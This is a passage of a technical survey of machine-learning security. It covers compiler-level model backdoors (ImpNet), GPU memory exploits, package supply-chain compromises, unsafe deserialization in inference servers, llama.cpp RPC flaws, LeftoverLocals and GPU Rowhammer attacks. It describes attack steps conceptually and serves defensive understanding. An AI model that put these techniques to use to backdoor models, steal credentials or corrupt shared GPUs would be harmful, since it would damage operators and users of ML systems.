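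Testing is much less useful against ImpNet because a tester is very unlikely to hit on the trigger. One alternative is to run every input twice, once with a little random noise added to destroy the trigger, and investigate any input whose two answers differ completely. This doubles the computation, and a trigger that survives the noise would defeat it. For the attacks based on rounding, the better precaution is to fine-tune a downloaded model on trusted data and then test it in the form and on the hardware used in deployment.

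### Who checks memory bounds in a GPU kernel

The compiler's output eventually runs as GPU kernels, and programmers also write kernels by hand. Suppose a kernel has to double each of 1,000 numbers. A GPU runs threads in blocks, and with 256 threads per block it needs four blocks, or 1,024 threads. The last 24 threads have no number to work on and, unless something stops them, will read and write past the end of the array.

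In CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++, the programmer has to stop threads from accessing memory past the end of an array by comparing each thread's position with the array's length. The language doesn't add this check, and a kernel without it will often appear to work.

OpenAI's Triton, which is unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, is a Python-based language in which the programmer works on blocks of numbers. Each time the kernel loads or stores data, the programmer supplies a mask, a set of true or false values that marks which positions are valid. If the mask is missing or wrong, an ordinary Triton pointer does not prevent out-of-bounds access. Some newer features can handle the edges of a tensor automatically. PyTorch's compiler generates many of its GPU kernels in Triton and is responsible for the masks in them.

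Mojo, a language from Modular, has ownership rules that prevent some memory errors, and its standard collections can check at runtime whether an index is in bounds. But GPU kernels in Mojo usually work with pointers or tensor views, for which the programmer generally writes the bounds check, as in CUDA. By contrast, the specification for WGSL, the language for GPU programs in web browsers, requires that an out-of-bounds access stay within the program's own data or have no effect, because browsers have to run code from any website.

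Leaving out the checks can save time, which adds up because a kernel that multiplies matrices may run billions of times. The missing checks would matter less if the GPU limited the damage from a mistake.

### Exploiting memory errors on a GPU

*GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) showed that NVIDIA's GPUs lacked protections that CPUs have had for years. Earlier researchers had found buffer overflows in CUDA programs but thought that attackers couldn't use them to run code. Guo's group repeated the work on newer GPUs and concluded that attackers could.

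A CUDA program has global memory, which all its threads share, and local memory, which is supposed to be private to each thread. The group found that every piece of local memory has a second address, through which any thread in the program can reach it. An overflow in a global array can therefore change another thread's private data. In some functions, that data includes the return address, where the GPU continues when the function ends, so an attacker who changes it can redirect the program.

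The tested GPUs allowed a page of memory to be both writable and executable, so an attacker could write code into a data buffer and run it. On a CPU, the attacker would face a rule against such pages.

Researchers demonstrated a GPU buffer overflow attack on an image-recognition service. One of the service's GPU functions copied part of the input into a fixed 64-element array without checking the length, so a remote user could overflow the array by sending an oversized image. The attack overwrote some of the model's weights. Because the weights stay in GPU memory between requests, all later users received answers from the damaged model. Changing 10% of the weights in the first layer cut the accuracy of one model, a vision transformer, from 93.64% to 0.09%.

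Guo's group had added the vulnerable function themselves. They found no exploitable overflow in a real ML framework and left the search to others, so their paper shows what an attacker could do with such a flaw but not how common the flaws are. There is reason to expect some, because an earlier study of 175 GPU programs, which Guo and colleagues cite, found 13 buffer overflows in seven of them. The missing length check is also the same type of mistake that fuzzers had repeatedly found in TensorFlow's operations.

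The group also tried return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of code already in memory. They found only 52 usable fragments in NVIDIA's library code and could not control the values that the attack wrote. The vision transformer was still 88.54% accurate even after the attack overwrote every weight in its first layer.

*CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) showed that this technique was more powerful than it had seemed. The researchers found 278 usable fragments in a newer version of the library and combined them with others that Guo's group had dismissed, which gave them enough to perform any computation. The result matters because NVIDIA could stop the simpler attack by making data non-executable, but attackers could still reuse existing code.

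Roels and colleagues also tested the available protections. Guo's group had written that NVIDIA did not use stack canaries, secret values that a function checks before it returns, to detect overflows. By 2025 NVIDIA's compiler offered them as an option but left them out of functions with no buffer larger than 40 bytes, and Roels and colleagues hijacked one such function. A failed check stopped only the kernel. The main program kept running and used the same secret for its next kernel, so an attacker could keep guessing. Roels and colleagues recommended a new secret for every launch, which they expected to add very little time.

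The two groups got different results on address randomisation, which places code and data at unpredictable memory addresses. Guo's group found that NVIDIA's library always loaded at the same address, while Roels's group found that the address changed. They used different GPUs and software versions, which may explain the difference. Both groups considered the protection too weak to rely on.

Developers can look for overflows before release with NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which checks a program as it runs but slows it down considerably. The research tool cuCatch is faster, but neither tool finds every error. Academics have proposed several ways to protect GPU programs in normal use, but according to Roels's group, none was in real-world use as of early 2025. Some were too slow, some missed certain kinds of memory access, and some needed new hardware.

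Recent Linux kernels and NVIDIA drivers can let GPU code use the host computer's memory directly, which saves programmers from copying data back and forth. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, presents an attack that starts in GPU code and uses this feature to reach the host's memory. A missing bounds check in a GPU kernel could therefore endanger the rest of the machine as well as the model.

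## Compromised packages and insecure serving software, 2022 to 2026

For five days in December 2022, people who installed the nightly build of PyTorch on Linux with pip, Python's standard installer, also received a program that could steal their files. Nightly builds are test versions that developers publish every day, ahead of the stable releases. The attacker only had to upload a package with the right name, without changing PyTorch's code or breaking into its servers. This required less skill than an attack through a compiler or a GPU kernel.

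### How a stranger replaced a PyTorch dependency

The nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, PyTorch's copy of the Triton language for GPU kernels. The attacker used dependency confusion, in which an installer finds two packages with the same name in different places and picks the wrong one. PyTorch's notice explains most of the sequence:

1. PyTorch's developers published torchtriton on their own package index, a server from which pip can download packages. They had not claimed the name on PyPI, the public index for Python, where anyone can register an unused name.
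2. Somebody else uploaded a package named torchtriton to PyPI, with added code that sent data from the user's machine to an outside server.
3. A user asked pip for the nightly build. pip searched PyTorch's index, but it also searched PyPI.
4. pip found two packages called torchtriton and installed the one from PyPI. PyTorch's notice says that PyPI takes precedence. More exactly, pip pools what it finds and normally takes the highest version number, which is no safer, because a stranger can choose any number.
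5. The malicious program ran when something imported the triton package. PyTorch did not do this by default, so some people who installed the package never ran the program.

The program collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. It also read the user's Git settings, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, but SSH keys are far smaller. It sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries, which normally look up the addresses of websites.

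PyTorch's developers learned of the package on 30 December. They renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. Users of the stable releases were never at risk. According to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the person who made the copy said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Victims could not confirm this and still had to replace their keys.

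### Attacks on the machines that build releases

PyTorch's developers could fix the naming problem in a day, but their build system had a deeper problem. Large projects automatically test every proposed change, and the machines that run the tests sometimes store the keys for publishing releases. Gao and colleagues cite reports from 2024 that attackers could have used PyTorch's build machines to inject malicious code.

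Researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan began their demonstration attack on PyTorch by getting a trivial correction accepted. GitHub, which hosts PyTorch's code, then treated them as previous contributors, so their proposed changes could start test jobs without a maintainer's approval. Some of these jobs ran on PyTorch's own machines, which were not wiped afterwards, so the researchers could leave a program running on a machine and collect access tokens from later, more privileged jobs. They reported the problem instead of publishing a malicious release.

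In December 2024 an attacker used a similar route against Ultralytics, a company whose package provides popular YOLO object-detection models. One of its automated jobs on GitHub inserted the branch name of a proposed change into a command. The attacker gave a branch a name that contained commands, and the job ran them. The attacker used this access to tamper with a cache that the release job used, so the official build process produced and published two infected versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

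The attacker added the malicious code to Ultralytics during the build, so reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed it. A few days later, the attacker used a publishing token that was still valid to upload two more infected versions directly to PyPI.

### The package compromises of 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. The package gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models, so a machine that runs it often holds keys to several paid services. In the first attack, on 24 March, they uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to credentials stolen through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran in its build pipeline.

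Both versions searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.7 hid the code in the file that runs LiteLLM's server. Version 1.82.8 also added a file named litellm_init.pth. PyTorch uses the same extension for checkpoints, but this was a different kind of file, which Python reads at startup for additional module locations. Python also executes any line in such a file that begins with "import", so the malicious code could run in every Python program on the machine, including those that never used LiteLLM.

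The March attack did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the server and its dependencies, because LiteLLM had pinned those dependencies to exact versions instead of accepting the newest. LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code on GitHub and found that they matched. Its *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that the firm Veria Labs independently reviewed the last 20 versions.

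LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, but it was compromised again in October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attackers stole GitHub tokens using a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked. Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that they used the tokens both to push malicious releases and to approve them. They published to Docker, which had been safe in March, as well as PyPI. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) identifies the PyPI version as 1.107.0. Like version 1.82.8, it ran when Python started, and it could also fetch and run further code.

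Attackers targeted PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising PyTorch training code, on 30 April. Versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 ran hidden code as soon as a program imported them. The code downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run a large, deliberately unreadable script, according to Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) describes malware that gathered developers' credentials and could spread by publishing infected versions of packages its victims maintained.

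Sonatype blames a compromised publisher account, which is plausible but not settled. Lightning said in its advisory, quoted by the AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026), that the cause was still under investigation.

Attackers compromised Microsoft's agent-framework package in November. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 came from the legitimate publisher on PyPI, probably because someone had taken over an account. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) puts the two uploads about half an hour apart. Like the LiteLLM attack, this one used a .pth file. Many cloud systems issue tokens that expire quickly, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. The malware got around this defence by requesting fresh tokens from GitHub and Microsoft's Azure cloud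 and sending them to the attacker immediately.

Someone who upgraded to one of these versions could not have detected the compromise from the package's name or publisher. Waiting a week before installing any new release would have avoided both attacks, because PyPI removed the March LiteLLM releases within hours, and Machine Herald reports 42 minutes for Lightning. However, waiting also delays security fixes by a week, which matters for anyone running a vulnerable server.

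### Why one bad package endangers the whole program

Stealing a developer's keys is serious in any language, but Python adds another danger because packages share memory. One small dependency changed PyTorch's value of pi, a global value that every part of a program can read.

Gao and colleagues also showed that a hostile package could alter local variables, which belong to a single function. When a program calls a function in the package, that function can look back through the call stack, Python's record of which functions are waiting for others to finish. It can then find and change its caller's variables, even ones it was never passed. The package's author can hide this code by putting it in a compiled extension and not releasing the source.

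Their proposed attack uses this access to damage a model's defences. They assume a careful victim who monitors the program for suspicious system calls and unusual network traffic. The credential stealers of 2026 might have set off such monitors because they read key files and contacted outside servers, while a package that only changes variables does neither.

Suppose a company's service looks for query patterns used to copy a model, and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. A hostile dependency could set the threshold so high that the alarm never sounds. The line of code that does this might look like an ordinary settings change, and a security reviewer would need to understand the defence to see the harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that protecting ML software requires ML expertise as well as the usual safeguards.

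They knew of no real attack of this kind, and all the real ML package compromises they cite were conventional. An attacker who can run code in a victim's program can usually profit sooner by stealing credentials, so the method mainly suits someone who wants to weaken a particular service for a long time without being noticed.

### ShadowMQ: one mistake in six inference servers

An attacker can reach a company's models without compromising a package if the inference server, the program that runs trained models for users, accepts dangerous messages. Large models often run across several GPUs or machines, so the parts of the server must send one another data. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version includes recv_pyobj, a function that receives a message and unpickles it.

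In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama language models, received messages with recv_pyobj, a function that unpickles the data it receives. The server accepted ZeroMQ connections without authentication, so anyone who could reach the socket could send a pickle that ran code. Like torch.load, recv_pyobj made it easy for developers to use pickle without noticing.

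Oligo then looked at other inference servers and found nearly identical code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, which The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) covered that November, lists six affected projects:

| Project | Identifier | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with a format based on JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
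| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added authentication of messages, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | Had not fixed it when Oligo published |

Some of the projects had copied the flaw from one another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no comparable evidence that NVIDIA copied its code, or that anyone copied Meta's. The developers in these cases may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

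The fixes also differ in strength. Meta and Modular removed the cause by using JSON and msgpack, which normally carry only data. NVIDIA used an HMAC, a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks it before unpickling, which avoids the mistake in the server that Nelson Elhage described in 2011. But an attacker who takes over a machine with the key can still send malicious pickles to the others. vLLM changed its default, but anyone who kept using the old engine was still at risk.

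The risk to vLLM users was narrower than the word "critical" suggests. According to vLLM's advisory, the flaw affected secondary machines, which unpickled data sent by the primary machine. An attacker had to control the primary machine or interfere with its traffic before using the flaw to spread to the rest of the cluster.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. The count is weak evidence of how many companies were vulnerable, because many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ and a program can expose a socket without unpickling the data it receives. Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no real victims.

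Nearly a year after the report, a similar problem appeared in LMCache, which stores a language model's intermediate results so that a server can reuse them. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, let an unauthenticated attacker run code through unsafe deserialization if LMCache was running in multiprocess mode and the operator had made the server reachable from other machines. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.6, which implies that 0.5.6 contains a fix.

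### Memory errors in Triton and llama.cpp

A server that doesn't use pickle can still be unsafe if its C++ code mishandles memory. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server (not the Triton language) runs models from several frameworks. In August 2025, NVIDIA fixed three flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) that researchers at Wiz had combined into one attack on the part of the server that handles Python models.

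Triton's main process exchanged data with its Python component through shared memory, a region that both could read and write. An oversized request made the server return an error message that included the region's private name. Triton also let clients name a shared memory region for their own inputs and outputs, but it did not check whether the name belonged to one of its internal regions. An outsider could therefore use the leaked name to read and change Triton's private data, and from there run code on the server without logging in.

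The error message revealed only a name, and the shared memory feature was useful to clients on the same machine. A reviewer considering either one alone might have rated it minor, as with the configuration flaw in Transformers.

llama.cpp is a C++ program that many people use to run language models on their own computers. It includes an optional RPC server, which lets one machine ask another to do part of the calculation (RPC stands for remote procedure call). The server has no authentication, so anyone who can reach its network port can send it commands.

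In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in how this server copied tensors. The server normally checks that the destination lies within a buffer it has set aside. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that it skipped this check when the destination tensor had no elements. An attacker could get the memory addresses of the buffers from the server, then describe an empty tensor at an address outside them and make the server write there. This could crash the server or let the attacker run arbitrary code. Empty tensors had also caused problems in TensorFlow, probably because programmers tend to assume that an object with no data is harmless.

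The flaw was at least the fourth serious one in the RPC server with a 2026 identifier:

| Identifier | What went wrong | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-34159 | The server skipped all bounds checks if a tensor's buffer field was 0 | Build b8492 |
| CVE-2026-39909 | The server could rerun a stored calculation using memory it had already released | Build b8585 |
| CVE-2026-78147 | The server did not validate a tensor's operation or that operation's settings | None recorded in the description |
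| CVE-2026-137567 | The server skipped a bounds check for empty destination tensors | Build b12658 |

The earlier repairs were narrow. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let an attacker read and write any of the process's memory. The fix rejected tensors whose buffer field was 0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-78147* records that it left other fields in the same messages unchecked. GitHub had automatically closed the report of this second problem because nobody had responded to it. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes a reuse of released memory that also let an unauthenticated attacker run code.

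According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), the November flaw affects only builds from b11450 onwards. These came well after the builds that fixed the first two flaws, so a later code change probably introduced it. Even a thorough review of the server in the spring could not have found it.

The practical danger was limited because most people run llama.cpp on one machine and never start the RPC server. ThreatRoundup listed no known attacks or public exploit code. The developers had warned that the server was a "fragile and insecure" proof of concept that nobody should run on an open network, but that warning only protects operators who read it and know which machines can reach the port. CVE-2026-137057, disclosed the same week, affected llama.cpp's ordinary server, which far more people use. A client could hang that server and exhaust its memory through the feature that forces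 a model's output to follow a grammar.

### What is specific to machine learning

Most of these failures can happen in any kind of software. Dependency confusion threatens any project that combines its own package index with a public one, and attackers steal publishing tokens from all kinds of developers. C programs have had missing bounds checks since the language was created. Machine Herald reports that the Lightning campaign also infected the JavaScript package intercom-client and the PHP package intercom-php.

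Gao and colleagues tested whether ML developers pay less attention to supply-chain security than other developers. They used a language model to help analyse discussions in the 50 most popular ML projects on GitHub and in 50 popular projects outside ML. The two groups discussed similar safeguards at about the same low rate. Within ML, frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch lagged behind the applications built on them. Discussions are an imperfect measure, since a team can secure its releases without discussing it in public, but the result is evidence that ML developers are not unusually careless.

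ML projects have more to protect. Transformers had about 300 dependencies, while none of the Python packages from the popular Linux projects in the study had more than 150. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), points out that training data is also a dependency. A company can replace a bad package by installing another version, but if it discovers that someone tampered with a dataset, it may have to retrain every model that used it.

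The serving flaws have more to do with how people build ML systems. Much of the code that connects machines, such as PyTorch's tools for distributing work, assumed a trusted network. Other developers then copied such code into products that might not run on one. In Python, pickle was the easiest way to send a complicated object, for much the same reasons that it was the easiest way to save a model.

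Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signed provenance, a tamper-resistant record of what went into a file and how it was built. Users who checked such records could have rejected the LiteLLM packages of March 2026, because the attackers uploaded them without going through the official build. Provenance would have helped much less against the first infected Ultralytics releases, which came from the project's own build system. It also works only if people use it. Hugging Face already let model authors sign their uploads with cryptographic keys, but few did, probably because managing keys was tedious and slowed uploading.

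## Graphics processors and other accelerators, 2024 to 2026

Installing only signed packages does not protect a company from programs that other users run on a shared graphics processor (GPU). From 2024 to 2026, researchers used ordinary GPU programs to read another user's chatbot replies, ruin another user's model and finally take control of the host computer.

### From one user to many

For decades, operating systems have limited each program on a CPU to its own memory and erased memory before giving it to another program. GPU makers had less reason to add these protections, because a graphics card drew one person's screen and any leftover data usually belonged to that person. Even so, researchers had shown that one program could partly reconstruct images that another had drawn.

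Outsiders had to discover basic facts about the chips by experiment because the makers published so little. NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses lie in the same bank, or section, of a card's memory, so Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, worked it out by timing pairs of reads, which took about four hours per bank.

Machine learning gave operators a reason to share GPUs between customers, because the chips are expensive and a single customer may leave one idle for much of the day. With time-slicing, a GPU runs different customers' kernels in turn, and everyone's data can stay on the card throughout. Some schedulers give each customer 250 milliseconds by default. NVIDIA also offers a service that runs several customers' kernels at once, and a feature called Multi-Instance GPU, which is the only one of the three methods that physically separates customers' memory.

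### LeftoverLocals

Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast local memory that its threads use as a scratchpad. A kernel that multiplies two matrices, for example, copies blocks of both into local memory because it uses each number many times. In January 2024 Trail of Bits disclosed that some GPUs left these numbers in local memory when a kernel finished, so the next kernel could read them even if it belonged to another user.

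The test for this flaw, which the firm named LeftoverLocals, uses two small programs:

1. The writer launches a kernel that fills all of the local memory with a known value, such as 123.
2. The kernel finishes. GPUs generally run one kernel to completion before they start the next.
3. The listener, which can belong to a different user or run in a different container, launches a kernel that reads local memory without first writing to it. The kernel copies whatever it finds to the GPU's main memory.
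4. The listener's CPU program searches the copy for 123. If the value turns up reliably, the GPU is vulnerable.

A listener needs fewer than ten lines of GPU code and no special privileges. Victims have little chance of noticing it, since nothing logs such reads. Trail of Bits ran the test on GPUs from seven vendors and reported the results with help from the CERT Coordination Center:

| Vendor | Result | Position at the start of February 2024 |
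| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | Leaked on a phone, a tablet and a laptop | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 laptop still leaked in January |
| AMD | Leaked on three GPUs | Still affected, with AMD looking into mitigations |
| Qualcomm | Leaked on two phones | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on the device tested, but Google found leaks on others | Fixed in a December 2023 release |
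| Arm | Some non-zero data, but never the writer's value | Arm said this was not a leak |
| Intel | No leak | No reply |
| NVIDIA | No leak | NVIDIA said its devices were not affected |

The amount of data leaked depends on how much local memory the chip has. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has about 5.5 MB across its compute units, and a listener could read all of it each time a kernel finished. The language model that Trail of Bits attacked had seven billion parameters in about 33 layers, each of which needed a matrix multiplication, so the listener could read about 181 MB (33 × 5.5 MB) per query.

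Even 181 MB is a small part of the data that passes through such a model, so the attacker couldn't copy all of it. The demonstration relied on the victim using a public model. The attacker collected enough leaked weights, around 80 MB in one pass through the layers, to identify the model, then downloaded a complete copy.

After that, the attacker needed only the input to the model's last layer. This layer computes y = Wx, where x is a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, W is a matrix of weights, and y gives a score for every token the model might produce next. W took up 128 MB, too much to steal, but the attacker already had it from the public copy. The vector x took up only about 4 KB, so it fitted in local memory, and it was easy to find because it nearly always had zeros on either side. The attacker multiplied the stolen x by W to get the scores, which revealed the token the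 victim was about to see, and repeated this for each token in the reply.

The reconstructed text was readable but imperfect. A token went missing if the listener ran too late, and appeared twice if the listener ran twice before the model produced another. Sometimes a similar word replaced the correct one, such as "Facebook" for the name of another technology company. Trail of Bits had made the attack easier by replacing one multiplication routine in the victim's program, llama.cpp, with a more conventional one that kept all of x in local memory. The firm says it could have achieved the same result with the original routine by using more complicated mathematics, but it did not demonstrate this.

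NVIDIA's GPUs dominate machine learning, so their immunity greatly reduced the practical damage. Academic researchers had earlier shown that NVIDIA GPUs leaked data between processes, including through local memory, and Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA knew about the problem because of that research. This is speculation, but it fits the pattern in the table. Intel's GPUs were also unaffected, so outside attention can't be the only reason a vendor prevents such leaks.

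The remedy is to erase local memory between kernels, before a listener can read it. The Mesa driver for AMD's GPUs already erased it with a separate kernel, but a listener's kernel could be queued between the victim's kernel and the erasing one and take the data. Users could instead add erasing code to their own kernels, but most ML users have never seen the kernels they run, which are inside libraries. A compiler may also remove the erasing code, because nothing later in the kernel reads the zeros.

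### Rowhammer on a graphics card

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data, not just read it as LeftoverLocals did. DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Reading any data activates the whole row that contains it. Activating one row thousands of times in quick succession disturbs the charge in nearby rows, and if a cell's charge changes enough before the next refresh, its bit flips. An attacker can therefore change somebody else's data by repeatedly reading their own data in a nearby row.

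Researchers had demonstrated this on CPU memory for more than a decade. GPUs were harder to attack because each read takes about four times as long and the memory refreshes more often. The chips also have a defence that tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Lin and colleagues attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, where the defence could track only 16 rows per bank, so they overwhelmed it by activating more.

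The researchers made up for the slow reads by using many threads at once. The A6000 refreshes all its rows about every 23 milliseconds, in some 16,400 steps, and their program fitted 24 activations between one step and the next. Spreading these over 24 rows activated each row about 16,400 times per refresh cycle. The most vulnerable cell they found needed about 12,300 activations, so the attack succeeded by a small margin. About 30 hours of hammering per bank produced eight bit flips across four banks. They found none on an A100, which has a different kind of memory called HBM, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

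### What one bit can do to a model

Eight flips in a 48-gigabyte card may seem negligible, but one is enough to ruin a model if it falls in the right place. Many models store their weights as half-precision numbers of 16 bits: one for the sign s, five for the exponent e, and ten for the fraction f. Leaving aside the lowest and highest exponents, which have special meanings, the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f/1024)

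The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 and f = 0, because 2¹⁴⁻¹⁵ = 0.5. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the first of these bits flips to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2³⁰⁻¹⁵ = 32,768. The network multiplies this weight by an input and adds the product to many others, so this product now dominates the sum. By contrast, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

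In the experiment, the attacker and the victim shared the card by time-slicing. The attacker released a block of memory that contained a known weak bit, and the memory manager gave the block to the victim, who loaded a model into it. Lin and colleagues tried four of their flips on five image classifiers, with up to 50 attempts per combination so that the flip would hit different weights. Two of the flips landed in the top exponent bit and cut the accuracy of ResNet50, for example, from 80% to less than 0.1%. With one of these, eight attempts were enough to destroy almost all the accuracy of the average model. The other two flips landed in the fraction and had almost no effect.

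The attack worked only because error-correcting code (ECC) was off. With ECC on, the card stores extra check bits and repairs any single flipped bit. NVIDIA said in a July 2025 notice that enabling ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). Newer chips with ECC built into the memory turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

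On the A6000, ECC took up about 6% of the memory and slowed ML programs by 3% to 10%. Two cloud providers were still renting out such cards with ECC off by default when the same group wrote its next paper. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) also recommends ECC and lists a dozen product lines with GDDR6 memory, although the researchers had tested only NVIDIA's cards.

### GPUBreach and the driver

A GPU uses page tables to translate the addresses in a program into physical locations in memory. The tables determine which memory each program can reach, and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them in the same memory as users' data. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used Rowhammer to corrupt them, again on an A6000 with ECC off:

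1. The attacker finds a weak bit and manipulates memory use until the driver places one of the attacker's own page tables over it.
2. Hammering flips the bit, which makes an entry in the table point to a different location.
3. The attacker gets the driver to place another page table at that location.
4. The attacker's program can now edit a page table as if it were ordinary data, and so give itself access to all the memory on the GPU.

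With this access, the group stole secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library. The key stayed in memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and they captured it in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also changed a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, which cut the accuracy of all five classifiers to about 0.1%. Checking the model's weights would not have revealed this change.

They then took over the host computer. Two other teams had demonstrated similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, but both required the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings. GPUBreach also worked with the IOMMU on.

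The IOMMU has to leave some memory open for the GPU and its driver to exchange messages. The driver runs with the operating system's full privileges, and Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where it used values from the GPU without checking them. One value set how many blocks the driver copied into a buffer with room for 16. A larger number made the driver overwrite the data next to the buffer, which an attacker could use to get root (full administrator) access.

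The driver did not check the values in those messages, which made sense if only NVIDIA's own firmware could write them. NVIDIA can add the missing checks in software, but it cannot fix weak memory cells that way. The flaws affected many driver versions, and the researchers reproduced the final stage of the attack on two other GPUs by simulating the bit flips. They reported the attack in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice, and Google paid a bounty of $600.

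### GPUThor and error-corrected memory

ECC stopped all the earlier attacks, partly because they produced so few bit flips that two almost never fell close together. Those attackers had activated the important rows no more often than the decoy rows that kept the memory's defence busy. When they tried to activate the important rows more often, the GPU often merged the repeated reads into one. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) spread the reads over different groups of threads so that the GPU kept them separate. They also found that the defence acted only about once in every 72 refresh steps. By timing their pattern around this, they activated the important rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

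The number of flips rose enormously:

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Most serious result | Protection that had to be off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | ECC |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | Root on the host | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Root on the host | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Root on the host | ECC and IOMMU |
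| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Root on the host | None in one case, otherwise IOMMU |

On these cards, ECC seems to add eight check bits to every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one wrong bit or detect two. Three wrong bits can look the same as a single error in a fourth bit. The GPU then flips that fourth bit, which was correct, and continues running.

The group could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider didn't let customers turn it on. They hammered four banks for about a day each. The card detected 94 errors that it could not correct, and silently miscorrected one other. Each detected error shut down everything running on the GPU until someone reset the card. By causing about one such error an hour, an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

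Both kinds of error could also lead to root access:

- After the silent error, the attacker's program kept running, so the group could continue as in GPUBreach. This worked with ECC and the IOMMU both on.
- After a detected error, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program. The group prepared the page tables in advance and needed less than one millisecond to change the host's memory. This worked only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable places.

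Finding a usable bit flip without setting off the card's defences took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The group assumed the attacker could learn certain addresses in the host's memory by other means. They found no bit flips on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tried.

NVIDIA was notified in April 2026 and issued new guidance in August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for scientists, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more. The company says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host.

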